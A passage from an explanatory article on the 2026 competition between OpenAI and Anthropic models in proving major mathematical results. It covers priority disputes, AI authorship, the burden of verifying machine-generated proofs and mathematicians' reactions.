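Harvey was more interested in Fable being public, and inferred that the breakthrough "may exceed one secret model". In the spring, Thomas Bloom had been surprised that most of the new AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates with public models, not from companies with stronger internal ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). That changed with OpenAI's May result. OpenAI has since used unreleased models for several of its biggest results, and Anthropic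 used one for its work on the zeta function in August. So a public model may have caught up on part of Astra's list, but the companies still had not released some of their strongest mathematical models.

In his newsletter, Marcus also read OpenAI's announcement as marketing. He thought the company was under heavy competitive pressure and needed a success, and that its public statements were often "better marketing than they are science". This reading later gained some support when Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had changed several benchmark figures after announcing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some of the changes favoured OpenAI by raising Astra's scores and lowering those of Anthropic's models, though they could have been honest corrections. Marcus was less suspicious of Alpöge, who also worked for a company with a commercial interest and had published much less evidence than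 OpenAI.

By September, some of the coverage no longer mentioned the Fable reply. Axios' *AI is changing math* compared the companies, but used Anthropic's zeta-function result instead of the five problems. Fable's reply had addressed specific problems, but the article quoted the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying the zeta-function result showed AI could do "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems".

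### Why not use Fable on unsolved problems?

An X account called IA Latinoamérica asked Alpöge why he didn't use Fable on unsolved problems. "What is the point of this exercise?" it added.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was a good question and answered that such runs help gauge how capable the models are, and that people were curious. He called Alpöge's work a "cool public service". He added that other people were already trying Fable and Sol on unsolved problems, sometimes with good results, but that they succeeded less often.

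The calibration argument is sound. If Fable fails on a problem that Astra has solved, the failure is evidence of a difference between the two models, provided they had similar budgets, whereas an open problem may be too hard for any current model.

Alpöge was also doing what the questioner wanted. He had refuted the Jacobian conjecture two weeks earlier, and he was working with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reported that they had been using Anthropic's models on this for about a year and made their main breakthrough on 15 August, two weeks after the exchange with OpenAI.

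### The results from May to November

The August exchange was one of several that year:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Employees soon report that Claude Mythos can do it too |
| 19 July | | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| 28 July | | Attack on HAWK |
| 1–2 August | Astra's ten results | Five of the ten with Fable, by Alpöge's account |
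| 10 August | | Improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
| 7–8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | Euler equations, by Alpöge and Buckmaster |
| 6 October | 706 results released together | |
| 20 November | | Riemann hypothesis, and a stronger Navier–Stokes result with Buckmaster |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. This resolved a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without friction.

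Neither company stayed ahead for long. OpenAI answered the Jacobian result with ten theorems 13 days later, and Alpöge answered five of them within a day. The Navier–Stokes proof was a bigger achievement than any earlier result in the exchange, but 73 days later Alpöge announced a stronger version and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, called the hypothesis the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Anthropic then had the more famous theorem, although OpenAI's list of results was longer.

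The table is a poor measure of the models, though. It records when the companies announced results, which can be weeks after they found them. The budgets also grew. OpenAI valued the tokens behind Astra's ten solutions at $2,000 in August, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes work at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

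Much of Anthropic's column also depends on one person, Alpöge. He announced a unit-distance result and the Jacobian counterexample, ran Fable on Astra's problems, helped check the zeta result, and worked on the Euler, Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge and Buckmaster also used models from several companies, including OpenAI, for their work on fluids. So the table compares groups of people with different budgets and tools, though some of the tools overlapped.

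The companies also learned from each other. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's own timeline of the proof starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. It ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with a generalized form of the hypothesis. If OpenAI had kept its result secret, Anthropic's proof might have come later or not at all.

### Priority measured in hours

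Mathematicians normally credit a theorem to whoever proves it first. Nobody argued about priority for the five problems in August, because Alpöge never disputed that OpenAI had published first. But the ten results had already shown that the time between competing discoveries was shrinking. Zhou's draft of a counterexample to Connes's conjecture was only five days older than OpenAI's announcement.

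In September the margin was 12 hours. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a Lean-checked proof about the Euler equations by 22 August and planned to write it up properly. OpenAI then heard a false rumor that they had solved a Millennium problem, and it acknowledges that the rumor prompted its attempt. According to Quanta Magazine, nearly 100 OpenAI agents took about 50 hours to settle the Euler question. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

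Alpöge and Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had heard about their work and rushed to publish. Buckmaster announced their results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own the next morning. Buckmaster apologized for one of their three papers, which he said could "only be described as AI slop". OpenAI conceded priority on the Euler equations and claimed it on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to work he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's models. The parties gave conflicting accounts, so this remains an allegation.

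Both teams relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called those two the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it "would have been nice to do this ourselves".

In a comment that Willison reposted on 9 September, Terence Tao looked beyond the dispute over credit and warned that even a rumor could now set off a "massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten" a problem before the original project had reached its full potential. Mathematicians might therefore stop telling others about promising ideas. He had described a related danger on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. In his scenario, as eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* summarizes it, a company solves Navier–Stokes in secret with huge computing power and adds almost nothing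 to mathematics.

OpenAI's account supports Tao's warning about rumors, but his scenario fits less well because OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone but raised questions about credit, authorship and access to the tools.

Unfinished work by people can also end up in the race. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. A colleague announced his draft of about 900 pages within hours of Alpöge's proof, although Masullo said it was far from ready.

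### Announcements before papers

Alpöge announced both the Jacobian counterexample and the Fable runs on X. This worked well for the counterexample because anyone could check the formula within minutes. But readers had only a list of numbers for the five problems until the papers appeared, and commentators were already drawing conclusions about Astra by then.

Speed also affects what other mathematicians write. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, says that tens of follow-up papers on the Jacobian result appeared within a week, many written with a lot of help from AI. He argues that company researchers have little reason to wait for a journal when they can get credit among their colleagues by publishing results themselves. He fears a literature in which nobody can tell which version of an argument is authoritative.

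The companies also disagree about who should sign an AI proof. Since May, OpenAI has signed its results "OpenAI". Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still uses its researchers' names. OpenAI argues that a human byline on a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. But David Holmes, who cowrote the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that an author also takes responsibility for mistakes and answers questions. The four papers on Anthropic's server name no author, so a reader who finds a gap in one doesn't know whom to ask.

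### More proofs than people can read

Bloom sees the same problem at the Erdős site. People with little mathematical training ask an AI to find, check and write up a proof, then post the resulting papers, which run to 100 to 200 pages. He told Quanta Magazine that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it".

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the work of solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two far more than the last two, so unread proofs pile up in between, a condition Tao calls "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes and rules about priority date from a time when proofs were scarce.

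By this measure, Fable's papers have not yet been through the second stage. Astra's ten proofs have passed it but had trouble with the third. Tao complains that AI texts explain trivial steps at length and rush through the new idea, and Henry Yuen had almost the same complaint about OpenAI's chapter on quantum games.

The Riemann proof, the most extreme case, consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid. Alpöge also posted a short outline in English. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

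Tao thinks some of the prestige of finding a proof first should go to the people who verify and digest it. Weinreich doubts that this will work, because checking large numbers of AI papers "sounds boring". He also points out that Tao's own digest of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas that Tao had got from an AI. Weinreich would rather mathematicians refused to use AI altogether. The response to his essay led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September. A separate statement by Fields Medalists, which described a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, had 8,000 signatures by then.

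Some mathematicians have changed what they work on. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

### Rival proofs as a check

The best argument for Alpöge's exercise is that mathematics benefits when a second party proves the same theorem. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted on 2 August that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. A rival proof in ordinary mathematical language also guards against mistakes in translating a problem into Lean. Even if OpenAI's Lean file had misstated Ehrhart's conjecture, a correct paper by Fable would still prove it.

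A second proof can also show something the first one doesn't. Fable's proof of the theorem on quantum games takes a different route, which gives researchers another method to build on. The stronger Navier–Stokes result in November also came from a rival that had lost the race to prove the original theorem.

But a second proof is a good check on a result only if someone has verified that proof too, and the exercise gave specialists four more papers to read when they already had too many.

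Formal proofs could reduce that burden. In another project, Anthropic had Claude produce the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days, 13 million lines of code and about six billion output tokens, which would cost around $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a multi-year effort to do the same, said that such techniques would reduce referees' work and make it possible to check AI-generated mathematics rigorously. Fable's four papers are much shorter than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic could probably have formalized at least some of them.

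Companies can also be compared without a race. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved without ever posting the solutions online. For the second batch, experts graded four AI systems' answers to ten such problems. Tao reports that at least one system gave an essentially sound solution to seven of them, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But the project isn't fully independent of the companies. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded it, and that some of their money went to research grants for the referees who judged their models.
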